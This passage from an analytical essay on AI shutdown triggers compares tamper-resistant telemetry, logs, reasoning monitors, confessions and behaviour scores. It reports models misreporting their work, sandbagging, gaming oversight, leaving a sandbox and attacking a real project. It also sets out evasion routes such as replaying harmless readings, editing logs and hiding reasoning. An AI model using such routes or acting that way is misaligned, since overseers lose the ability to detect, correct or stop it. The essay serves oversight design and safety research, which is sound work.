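They argue that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as inference on it, so an evader can spread the energy use over time but can't avoid it. They did not measure how much each disguise slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp reported losses of 28–69% for four disguises of the same general kind, and those figures are probably the best guide to the slowdown.

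The classifier mislabelled about 3% of harmless activity as training. If that rate applied to each half-minute window, a trigger that needed only one window labelled as training would stop a chip doing harmless work about 88 times a day.

### Why a better classifier doesn't detect forged readings

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp object that software under the operator's control reads the counters, so the operator could invent values or replay a recording of permitted work while forbidden work runs. The description of Rahman's follow-up project on the funding site Manifund acknowledges weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries and in any operating system that runs alongside the AI's work, and the project uses external sensors instead.

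If the trigger receives a recording of harmless work, it trips as often as it would on harmless work:

P(trip | dangerous activity, harmless readings replayed) = P(trip | harmless activity) = false-trip rate

Replaying a recording of harmless activity would trip Rahman and Tajdari's classifier in about 3% of windows. It would never trip a perfect classifier, which would classify every window as harmless. Improving the classifier therefore makes a replay slightly safer for the AI.

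An independent power meter can expose some forgeries. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with the power drawn at the wall socket. For undisguised work, the two rose and fell together, with a typical error of 38 watts. Several disguises kept the central processor busy, and this activity showed up on the meter but not in the GPU's counters. An AI that replays old readings would also have to keep its real power use roughly in line with them.

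Whether the AI can forge readings depends on its permissions. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents GPU time from an operator who owns the machines. The customer controls only its own programs, and the cloud company reads the counters from outside those programs. An AI agent confined to a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) is much like the customer, while an agent with an administrator's password for the host machine is like the operator.

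### Signing the readings inside the chip

The remedy is for the chip to sign its readings before any outside software handles them. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their results depend on but that they did not build or test:

- The monitoring program must take readings from a source that neither the AI nor the operator can alter.
- The chip must sign each message with a key built into the hardware. The message must include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that an old recording fails the check.
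- The verifier must be able to confirm that the monitoring program is the approved version, and not a copy that labels everything as inference.

A signature proves which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the reading is true. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes a device signing statements it "believes to be true", which would be false if somebody had tampered with its sensor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists protection against physical tampering by well-funded attackers, including states, as an open challenge. The AI could also block the readings, so a missing reading should count as a warning and, if the gap lasts, as a trip.

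Only part of this exists at the end of 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes GPUs that can sign reports on their own state, a process called attestation, using keys fused in at manufacture. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks such reports for one or more NVIDIA H100 or B200 chips. The reports help establish that a chip is genuine and correctly configured, but a trigger needs data on how the chip is being used.

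NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, collects power, temperature and utilisation readings through a program on the host machine. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). The signed evidence NVIDIA describes covers the chip's integrity and configuration. The service checks this evidence daily or on demand, but only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't mention signatures on the usage readings, so a chip could apparently pass its daily check while a tampered program on the host reported false utilisation.

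A verifier could also test the chip instead of trusting its counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving the GPU specified calculations and timing its answers. A chip that is busy with something else answers more slowly, and data that isn't in the chip's own memory takes longer to reach. The method doesn't require trusted firmware, but it provides better evidence of how busy a chip is than of what the chip is doing.

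### Slowing the chip from within

Protected hardware could also respond when a trigger trips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes small circuits that slow an AI down by restricting the chip's fast memory. A language model reads the whole prompt before it starts writing its answer. In simulations of an A100, making the main cache eight times slower to respond cut writing speed by 80% but reading speed by only 3%. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size instead slowed reading more than writing.

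Each circuit would need at most roughly 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible addition to a GPU. The slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect. At the A100's 1,410 million cycles a second, that is about 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds given in the paper.

If a trigger fires by mistake, slowing the chip does less damage than shutting it off, because other work on the chip can continue. An 80% cut in speed makes a task that depends on writing speed take five times as long, which gives people time to investigate, but it would do little to stop the theft of a password.

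The design assumes that nobody can alter the circuits and that no software can reach their controls. This helps only if the path that carries the command to slow down has the same protection. Ma and Forzani require that path to stay within the same protected hardware, and the chip to check any command from outside cryptographically. The check prevents an outsider from causing false trips with fake commands, but it doesn't prevent the AI from blocking a real one. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licensing scheme that could help, in which the chip works only with a valid licence. If licences expired every hour, blocking all messages would stop the chip within an hour, but a long network failure would stop it too.

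Ma and Forzani leave it to others to work out how to detect dangerous behaviour. If the trigger variable is a counter whose readings are not cryptographically signed, an AI that controls the host can keep the reading low, so the command to slow down is never sent.

### Logs by the AI and logs about the AI

A log can record far more about an action's purpose than a counter can. An entry recording that an agent deleted a patient's file is much more relevant to harm than a reading of 80% utilisation. How hard a log entry is to manipulate depends on who writes it.

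Suppose an agent has to correct 12 records in a hospital's database, and it also deletes a thirteenth. It can leave the deletion out of its own work log. But the database keeps a separate log of every change it makes, so deleting the record through the database creates an entry there. To hide the deletion, the agent would have to alter the database's log. An AI may well try something like this, as OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts in July 2026.

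The database's log is independent only if the agent can't edit it. An agent with administrator access may be able to change both the records and the log. The operator can prevent this by immediately sending each entry to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies a similar principle to data centres, using network taps and a separate auditing environment so that the parties don't need a chip they both trust.

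An independent log covers only what passes through the layer that keeps it. A log of commands may record that an agent ran a script but not what the script did. An agent with a choice of tools can also use the one with the least detailed log.

Another possible trigger variable is the number of changes that appear in the database's log but not in the agent's. To keep this number at zero, the agent must either report the deletion or tamper with the database's log. Some mismatches will be harmless, such as those caused by software automatically repeating a failed request, so the operator would need to measure how often harmless mismatches occur in permitted work.

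### What a chain of hashes can expose

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each hash is calculated from its log entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it.

Real systems use cryptographic hashes, but simple arithmetic can show how a hash chain works. Suppose a log records how many megabytes an agent sends each hour. Starting from 1, we calculate each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new entry, and taking the remainder after dividing by 101.

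| Log | Entries | Hash after each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3, 40, 5 | 10, 9, 68 |
| With 4 in place of 40 | 3, 4, 5 | 10, 74, 18 |

If the log is accurate when written, the verifier receives 68 after the third hour. If someone later changes the 40 to a 4, the verifier can recalculate the chain, get 18, and know that the log has changed. But if the agent sends 40 megabytes and writes 4 at the time, the verifier receives 18 from the start. Recalculating also gives 18, so the false log passes the check. The log also passes if the agent never writes an entry.

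With this toy rule, a forger could easily find other entries that also give 68. A good cryptographic hash makes that infeasible in practice. The verifier must still keep its own copy of the latest hash, because otherwise a forger could change an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on. A forger can still edit entries written since the verifier last received a hash without being detected, so an hourly copy leaves up to an hour of the log unprotected.

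### Ranking counters and logs by who controls them

The table ranks counters and logs from hardest to easiest for the AI to falsify.

| Counter or log | Who controls the path from event to record | What the AI needs to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage readings signed inside the chip (not yet a standard product) | Chip maker | A flaw in the chip, or someone to tamper with it |
| Log kept by another organisation's service | That organisation | A break-in there |
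| Counters or logs on the operator's machines, outside the AI's permissions | Operator | An administrator's password, or help from an engineer |
| Counters or logs on machines where the AI has administrator access | Operator and AI | Nothing more |
| Log that the AI writes about itself | AI | Nothing more |

A hash chain helps with the logs in the middle of the table, where the risk is that someone edits an entry later. It adds little to a log that the AI writes about itself, because the AI can make the original entry false.

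The rows are ordered only by how hard the records are to falsify. Even with signed readings, an AI can disguise its training, though Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest it would usually be caught unless it knew the classifier well. Only the top two rows offer much protection against a dishonest operator, and the second does so only if the other organisation is independent of the operator. An honest operator can already move its counters and logs from the bottom two rows to the third by removing the AI's administrator access and having another layer keep the records.

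## Using the AI's own reports, its visible reasoning and scores of its behaviour

Power and traffic-volume readings hardly distinguish an agent that attacks a hospital's software from one that helps fix it. The agents differ in what they are trying to do, which is most likely to show in their reports about their work, their written reasoning, and assessments of what their actions are for. These variables therefore indicate the danger more directly than any meter reading does.

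These triggers rely on values that the AI itself produces. A false self-report takes the AI little more effort than a true one, and storing reports in a tamper-proof log does not make them accurate. The AI also writes its visible reasoning, but it needs much of that text to solve hard problems and can fail if it leaves parts out. The AI can change a behaviour score only by acting differently or misleading the monitor that assigns it.

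### Self-reports and confession training

Models can misreport their work even when nobody has asked them to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, such as falsely reporting that they had completed an action or checked their work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims about four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Such a claim may do little harm in itself, but a shutdown trigger that relied on these reports would be using unreliable information about what the model had done.

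OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make self-reports more reliable. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and names anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model grades the confession for honesty, and this grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that the researchers used this procedure in a quarter of the training. If a model cheats on a coding test and then admits to it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for the admission. In a follow-up quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model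 can turn itself in.

On tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. A missed-trip rate counts only the violations:

P(no confession | violation) = P(violation and no confession) / P(violation)

The missed-trip rate would be 8.8% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model confessed to nearly 90% of its violations in some hacking tests, leaving about one in ten unreported.

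In another experiment, the model was trained with a weak grader and learned to fool it with its answers, so their true quality fell. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until they reported nearly every violation. OpenAI thinks this is because a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a consistent false one.

Connecting the confession to a shutdown trigger would change the conditions that made it honest. In the experiments, confessing had no bad consequences for the model. With a trigger attached, confessing ends the task, so it again affects whatever the model is pursuing. If stopped runs also earn less reward, further training will teach the model to confess less. An operator could avoid that by training the model with the trigger disconnected, but a model trying to finish its task would still have a reason not to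 confess.

Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. That is reassuring about deception, but an agent that drifts out of bounds one sensible-looking step at a time may also fail to detect that it has anything to confess. The confessions also came after the model had finished its answer, which is too late if an agent has already deleted a database.

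OpenAI called the work, which used small-scale training, a proof of concept. In September 2026, it still mentioned confessions only as one possible supplement to reading a model's reasoning. Asking a model what it did gave less encouraging results in a test described in the Astra system card. The evaluation company Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

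### What a monitor can learn from the chain of thought

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads the reasoning the AI writes before answering or acting, and checks it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The advantage is greatest when the actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its answers look the same whether it lacks the skill or is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), but its reasoning may show that it knew the right answer.

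OpenAI summarises a monitor's performance in a number called g-mean², which in the terms used for triggers is

(1 − missed-trip rate) × (1 − false-trip rate)

A monitor that catches 90% of misconduct and wrongly flags 10% of harmless work scores 0.81. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

On this measure, Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In one test, this was because Astra hid a leak of confidential figures less skilfully, so the monitor's higher score did not reflect better intentions.

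OpenAI then gave Astra forbidden tasks and, in most of these tests, told it to avoid detection. The table shows how often monitors caught it.

| What Astra did | What the monitor read | How often the monitor caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target, with no mention of a monitor | Reasoning only | 100% |
| The same, after OpenAI mentioned the monitor but did not ask for evasion | Reasoning only | Substantially less than 100% |
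| The same | Reasoning and actions | 100% |
| Secretly solved a maths problem that needs long reasoning | Reasoning and actions | Always |
| Sabotaged a copy of OpenAI's internal services | Reasoning and actions, with a monitor built for this test | Nearly always |
| Deliberately failed questions about dangerous knowledge | Reasoning only | Less than 11% (Sol: nearly 100%) |
| The same | Reasoning and answers, with the first layer of OpenAI's working monitor | Close to 0% |

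A monitor that sees an AI's actions detects attacks and sabotage well, whatever the reasoning contains, because the actions themselves are incriminating. Sandbagging produces only wrong answers, so the monitor depends most on the reasoning to detect it, and in those cases Astra could keep incriminating evidence out of its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that Astra is already underperforming on safety tasks it dislikes.

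The specialised monitor's success also doesn't carry over fully to a trigger in daily use. OpenAI's working system ranks its alerts, and only the highest rank pages the security team. Astra sometimes completed the sabotage without setting off an alert of that rank. A shutdown trigger tied to the highest rank would have missed those runs, even where they set off a lower-ranked alert.

### The price of clean reasoning, and how training lowers it

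To hide misconduct from someone reading its reasoning, a model has to control what it writes while thinking. OpenAI measures this control by giving models harmless instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

A model can also avoid writing the incriminating reasoning, but it then gives up every dangerous task that is too hard to do without it. That is most of what it loses by manipulating the variable, and the loss is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. It expresses difficulty as a length of time, which was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 for Astra, although Astra's figure may be too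 high if it had seen some of the problems in training. If other kinds of work resemble maths, an AI like Astra can do far more than its predecessor without leaving anything for the monitor to read. The monitor did notice every maths problem in OpenAI's test, but those were longer, needing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, and the reasoning looks the same to the grader in both cases. BestHub's *Can We Trust AI?*, a summary of OpenAI's research, describes an experiment in which training for obscure reasoning sharply reduced what monitors could detect in all 13 tests, while performance fell on only one kind of task.

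Developers can try to avoid this by never grading the reasoning, but they can expose it to the grader by mistake. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let its reward code see the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Avoiding such errors may not be enough either. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. The company is still looking for the cause, and has found only that this control grew along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

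This seems to be a recent change. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's test suite, followed two earlier models through training and found little loss of monitorability on average, though on some tasks the reasoning became shorter and harder to monitor. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the answers. OpenAI is also studying activation monitoring, which uses the numbers inside the model as it runs and so doesn't rely on what the model writes.

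A verifier outside the company may see only summaries of the AI's reasoning, and may not always get those. When AISI tested Astra through the interface that customers use, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A trigger that treated every missing summary as a warning would go off constantly, while one that ignored the gaps would have no summaries to check for most of the attack.

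### Behaviour scores and the recognition of tests

A behaviour score can come from a monitor that watches the AI at work or from a test run beforehand. In September 2026, live monitoring caught an OpenAI model in training that had got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An automatic trigger could have avoided most of that delay.

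It is harder to establish how much misconduct such monitors miss. AISI used one to count how often models cheated in its evaluations, refined it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds because it cannot check the monitor against cheating that no one has found.

Tests have the advantage that the tester knows what the right behaviour is. But a test of alignment has to establish what a model will do when it has the opportunity, which AISI considers a much harder scientific problem than establishing what it can do. A model that recognises the test may behave well only there. If it misbehaves at a rate *b* when it takes the situation to be real, and behaves perfectly in the share *r* of test cases that it recognises, the measured rate is

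(1 − *r*) × *b*

If *b* is 10%, a model that recognises half the cases scores 5%, but a model that recognises all of them scores zero whatever the value of *b*.

Models recognise tests often enough for it to matter. Apollo found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting it reports and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, because of those rates and the short time it had for testing. The rates count only written references, and a model that can leave things out of its reasoning can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

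One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its employees, replayed the conversations up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each continue them with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that recognising the test does not fully explain Astra's improvement over Sol, at least for everyday coding. It is weaker evidence about rare and severe dangers, which 54,000 ordinary tasks may not contain.

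A model could also learn about a test from its training data. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that a relevant paper came out before Astra's knowledge cutoff and that some of the test material is public, but it treats the effect as speculative.

A safe model can also look dangerous if it attacks a target only because it has correctly worked out that the target is fake. AISI raises this possibility about its own tests of Astra. The model carried out simulated attacks on outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

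### The UK institute's replays

In July 2026, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated computer network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. After failing to get the information it was after, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, unusual data leaving its systems alerted the security team to the attack, which the institute had not been looking for.

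On 23 October, AISI published its replays of the attack in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then let it continue in some runs and asked it in others whether continuing would be harmful. The model often answered that it would be. In the runs where it was allowed to continue, it attacked at the same rate even after the researchers edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

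The reasoning from these runs would have been a poor guide for a monitor. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated, and that it never mistook simulated targets for real ones. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. As Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* explains, such reasoning makes a harmful action look harmless to anyone relying on it. The model does this without writing anything it recognises as a lie.

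Oddly, asking the model directly worked better. Pausing the agent before each risky step to ask whether the step would do harm, and tripping the trigger if it said yes, would have stopped many of these attacks, as long as the model still answered as it did when its answers had no consequences. Confessions are fragile because they depend on the same condition.

When Anthropic ran its own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The lower rates could mean that those models are safer, better at spotting a test, or both. The attack rate alone can't separate these explanations, so a threshold based on it could pass those models whichever is true.

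An operator also cannot excuse an attack because the model thought it was in a simulation. Anthropic found four other incidents in which it had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

After the Mythos 5 attack, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged it immediately. OpenAI has similarly said, also after the fact, that a reasoning monitor would have caught its agents in July.

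### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

The best argument for behaviour scores is OpenAI's decision, confirmed on 28 September 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at the company, said that the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it reports its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not name them. The model had become less prone to giving up on difficult tasks, and Mint describes a trade-off between that persistence and the risk of unauthorised action.

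Power meters, byte counters and GPU utilisation figures would not have revealed any of this. A model that asks permission before it uses a tool draws about the same power as one that doesn't, and a false account of finished work is about as long as a true one.

People made the decision, so this was not strictly a shutdown trigger. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a similar test already in use, an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

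A bad score deserves more trust than a good one, because a model that manipulates its scores to stay in use will try to look safe. If GPT-6.1 Astra had recognised every test and wanted to pass, it would have passed, so whatever it recognised, it did not hide the problem. The main exception is a model that misbehaves because it believes the situation isn't real, but the Mythos 5 replays give a reason not to assume that this explains a bad score. An operator can therefore reasonably stop a model because it failed such a test, but it is much harder to justify letting a model run without other safeguards because it passed.

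### Deliberate manipulation and by-products of training

Manipulation is deliberate when the AI takes the trigger or the test into account and acts to get a safe reading. OpenAI calls one form of this "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result was supposed to measure. An experimenter can look for this by changing only what the model knows. For example, Astra's reasoning revealed every attack on the planted target until OpenAI mentioned the monitor, which was the only change to the task.

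Training can also distort these signals as a by-product, even if the model has no such knowledge. If training favours short reasoning, the monitor has less to read. If it favours reports that please a grader, the reports become more optimistic. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may come to believe whatever lets it continue, which may be how Mythos 5 came to believe, mistakenly, that its targets were simulated. Everything in AISI's account can be explained without assuming that the model was trying to fool a monitor.

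The trigger's threshold rests on an estimate of how often dangerous activity produces a safe reading, and that estimate is wrong if the readings have shifted, whatever the reason. When OpenAI told the models Sol and Astra to evade a monitor that read only their reasoning, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. An operator who had set a trigger using Sol's results and kept it for Astra would have gone from missing almost no sandbagging to missing about nine cases in ten, with no change to the monitor, the threshold or the equipment.

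The remedies differ, though. The operator can detect a by-product by repeating the measurement on each new model with a fresh set of positive controls, which are deliberate tests with activity known to be forbidden. Deliberate manipulation can affect the repeat measurement as well. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning less revealing during a test of the monitor, the monitor caught less of its cheating. Astra could not make its reasoning more revealing when asked. Such a model can't make the monitor look better than it is by adding evidence on request, but it could behave normally during the test and hide its reasoning afterwards. The operator would then set the threshold from the wrong readings.

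## Weighing resistance to manipulation against relevance to the danger

A behaviour score is more relevant to most dangers than a power reading, but the AI can usually manipulate the score more easily. A designer choosing between them can roughly quantify each trigger's relevance and resistance to manipulation, then work out which would stop more dangerous activity.

### A break-even calculation

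Suppose an operator can connect a shutdown trigger to either a behaviour score or a power meter. In this invented case, the score catches 95% of dangerous runs if the AI leaves the reading alone, but only 20% if the AI manipulates it. The meter catches 60% and 55%. If *m* is the probability that the AI manipulates the reading during a dangerous run, the catch rates are:

- behaviour score: 0.95 − 0.75*m*
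- meter: 0.60 − 0.05*m*

Both triggers catch 57.5% of dangerous runs when *m*, the probability of manipulation, is 0.5. The meter is the better choice when *m* is higher.

For any other pair of variables, let *a* and *a*′ be the catch rates of the more relevant variable without and with manipulation, and *b* and *b*′ those of the variable that is harder to manipulate. The break-even point is

*m** = (*a* − *b*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*b*′ − *a*′)]

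The score leads by 35 percentage points without manipulation, and the meter leads by the same margin with it, so the break-even point is 50%. If a better monitor still caught 40% of manipulated runs, the meter's lead would shrink to 15 points and the break-even point would rise to 70%.

The formula applies only if the power meter does better than the score under manipulation. When the danger is a stolen password, the meter trips no more often than its false-trip rate, perhaps 3% of the time, so even a badly manipulated score that catches 20% of cases is better.

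### How likely the AI is to manipulate the reading

The probability of manipulation depends partly on which variable the designer chooses, because an agent that plans around the trigger will manipulate it if doing so doesn't hinder the agent too much. An agent that merely drifts out of bounds won't manipulate any variable. Suppose the AI would manipulate the score in 80% of dangerous runs but the meter in only 10%, because disguising its power use would slow it down. The score would then catch 35% of dangerous runs and the meter 59.5%.

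The designer should also compare triggers by how much harm they prevent instead of how many dangerous runs they catch. Suppose that in nine dangerous runs out of ten the agent drifts and does $1 million of damage, and in the tenth it evades the trigger on purpose and does $20 million. That one run accounts for 69% of the harm. A trigger based on the meter would catch fewer runs than one based on the score, but it would prevent about $16.4 million of damage instead of $12.6 million.

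Nobody can yet estimate *m* well for a capable AI. A designer who has no idea of its value could compare the worst cases, which are 20% for the score and 55% for the meter. This is reasonable for a disaster that can happen only once, but too cautious for everyday mistakes, where it gives up 35 points of detection to guard against manipulation that rarely happens.

### The costs of false and missed trips

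The calculation so far ignores false trips. Let *d* be the share of runs that are dangerous, *L* the cost of a missed trip, *C* the cost of a false trip, and *f* the false-trip rate. The expected loss per run is

*dL*(1 − catch rate) + (1 − *d*)*Cf*

With *f*₁ for the score's false-trip rate and *f*₂ for the meter's, the meter gives the lower loss when

*m* > 0.5 + (1 − *d*)*C*(*f*₂ − *f*₁) / (0.70*dL*)

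Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous and a missed trip costs $10 million. The table shows how likely manipulation must be before the meter becomes the better choice.

| Cost of a false trip | Score 1% false trips, meter 3% | Score 3% false trips, meter 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| $10,000 | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| $100,000 | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| $200,000 | The score is always better | The meter is always better |

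False trips hardly affect the choice of trigger when each one costs $10,000 or less, but they can decide it at $200,000. At that price, a meter with 3% false trips is barely worth having, because it prevents at most $6,000 of expected damage per run and its false trips cost $5,994.

Raising the cost of a missed trip from $10 million to $100 million has the opposite effect, lowering the 78.5% in the table to 52.9%. For the worst dangers, the choice therefore depends almost entirely on the catch rates, unless a false trip is itself a disaster, as it might be in a hospital.

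### Distorted measures and noisy ones

Employers face a similar choice when they decide what to pay people for. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes every performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. Roughly, distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what the organisation wants, and risk is variation that the worker can't control. Paying surgeons for each operation involves little risk but a lot of distortion, since they can earn more by operating on people who don't need surgery. Paying them by how long their patients live would reduce the distortion, but luck would affect their pay much more. Baker argues that many difficult problems in designing pay are trade-offs between these two properties.

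For a shutdown trigger, distortion corresponds to the ways an AI can produce a safe reading without being safe, and risk corresponds to the harmless variation that causes false trips. The remedies are harder to transfer. In standard models of pay, risk matters because workers dislike an uncertain income, but an AI may not care about uncertainty. An employer can also tie only a small part of a salary to a doubtful measure, whereas a shutdown is all or nothing. An operator could instead slow the AI down in proportion to the reading.

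### Giving less weight to data that can be manipulated

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight to give a doubtful measure. In their model, a designer wants a decision *y* to match some hidden quality *η*, such as how relevant a website really is to a search. The designer sees only the data *x* and applies the rule *y* = *βx* + *β*₀, where *β* is the weight on the data. A website's owner wants a high ranking and inflates the data. In the simplest version,

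*x* = *η* + *βγ*

where *γ* is the owner's skill at manipulation. The more weight the designer gives the data, the more the owner inflates it. If *η* and *γ* are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and *β*₀ makes the decision right on average, the expected squared error is

(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

The first term is the error from giving true quality too little weight, and the second is the error from manipulation.

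| How the designer sets the weight | Weight *β* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1 |
| Assumes nobody will manipulate it | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps refitting the rule to new data until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Taking the data at face value is no better here than ignoring it. Refitting removes most of the error and gives the data a weight of 0.68, which would be best if the data stayed the same. The designer can do slightly better by setting the weight a little lower. So close to the best fit, a small reduction does almost no harm, and it gives owners less reason to manipulate the data, which makes the data more accurate.

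The designer has to keep the weight at 0.59. At that weight the data improves so much that refitting would give 0.74, and a designer who switched to 0.74 would bring the manipulation back. Frankel and Kartik expect competing colleges to do this with test scores, because each college individually gains by using the scores fully. An AI company that refits its trigger to recent behaviour has the same temptation, which is a reason to let a verifier fix the weight.

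Frankel and Kartik suggest that a designer with several kinds of data should most reduce the weight on those that are easiest to manipulate. For example, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of someone's credit history if that is harder to change than how much of their credit they are using.

Their model assumes that people manipulate a measure in proportion to the weight placed on it. An AI facing a shutdown trigger gains a great deal by getting a reading just below the threshold, but nothing by lowering it if it stays above. The assumption therefore fails for an ordinary trigger, though it might roughly hold for one that slows the AI down gradually.

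In the model, the error also comes from differences in skill. If everyone had the same known skill, the designer could subtract the manipulation. Copies of one AI model probably have similar skill, but nobody knows how skilled they are, so the designer still can't subtract the manipulation.

The advice can reverse if skill at manipulation is itself valuable, as it might be for a college that wants students who are good at preparing for tests. In the case in the table, the designer should give the data more weight than refitting suggests once this skill makes up over 38% of what the designer wants. That exception doesn't apply to shutdown triggers, because skill at evading them makes an AI more dangerous. The general advice to rely less on manipulable readings probably applies to AI, although the specific numbers do not.

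*Test Design Under Falsification*, by Skreta and Perez-Richet, studies a test whose input an agent can falsify at a cost, which is closer to a trigger. Frankel and Kartik cite Skreta and Perez-Richet's work on how noise can improve a test that people can manipulate. If noise keeps an AI from predicting exactly where a trigger will trip, the AI has to stay further below the threshold to be safe, which costs it more. But the noise will also trip the trigger on some harmless work.

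### Insurance that pays on a measured event

An ordinary insurer inspects the damage and pays for the loss. The policyholder can exaggerate the damage, or take less care of the house because the insurer will pay, which is called moral hazard. Parametric insurance instead pays according to an objective measure of the event that caused the damage. Wharton's *Parametric Insurance for Disasters* (2020) gives wind speed and the height of a river as examples. A homeowner can't increase the wind speed, and the insurer can pay sooner because nobody has to inspect the house.

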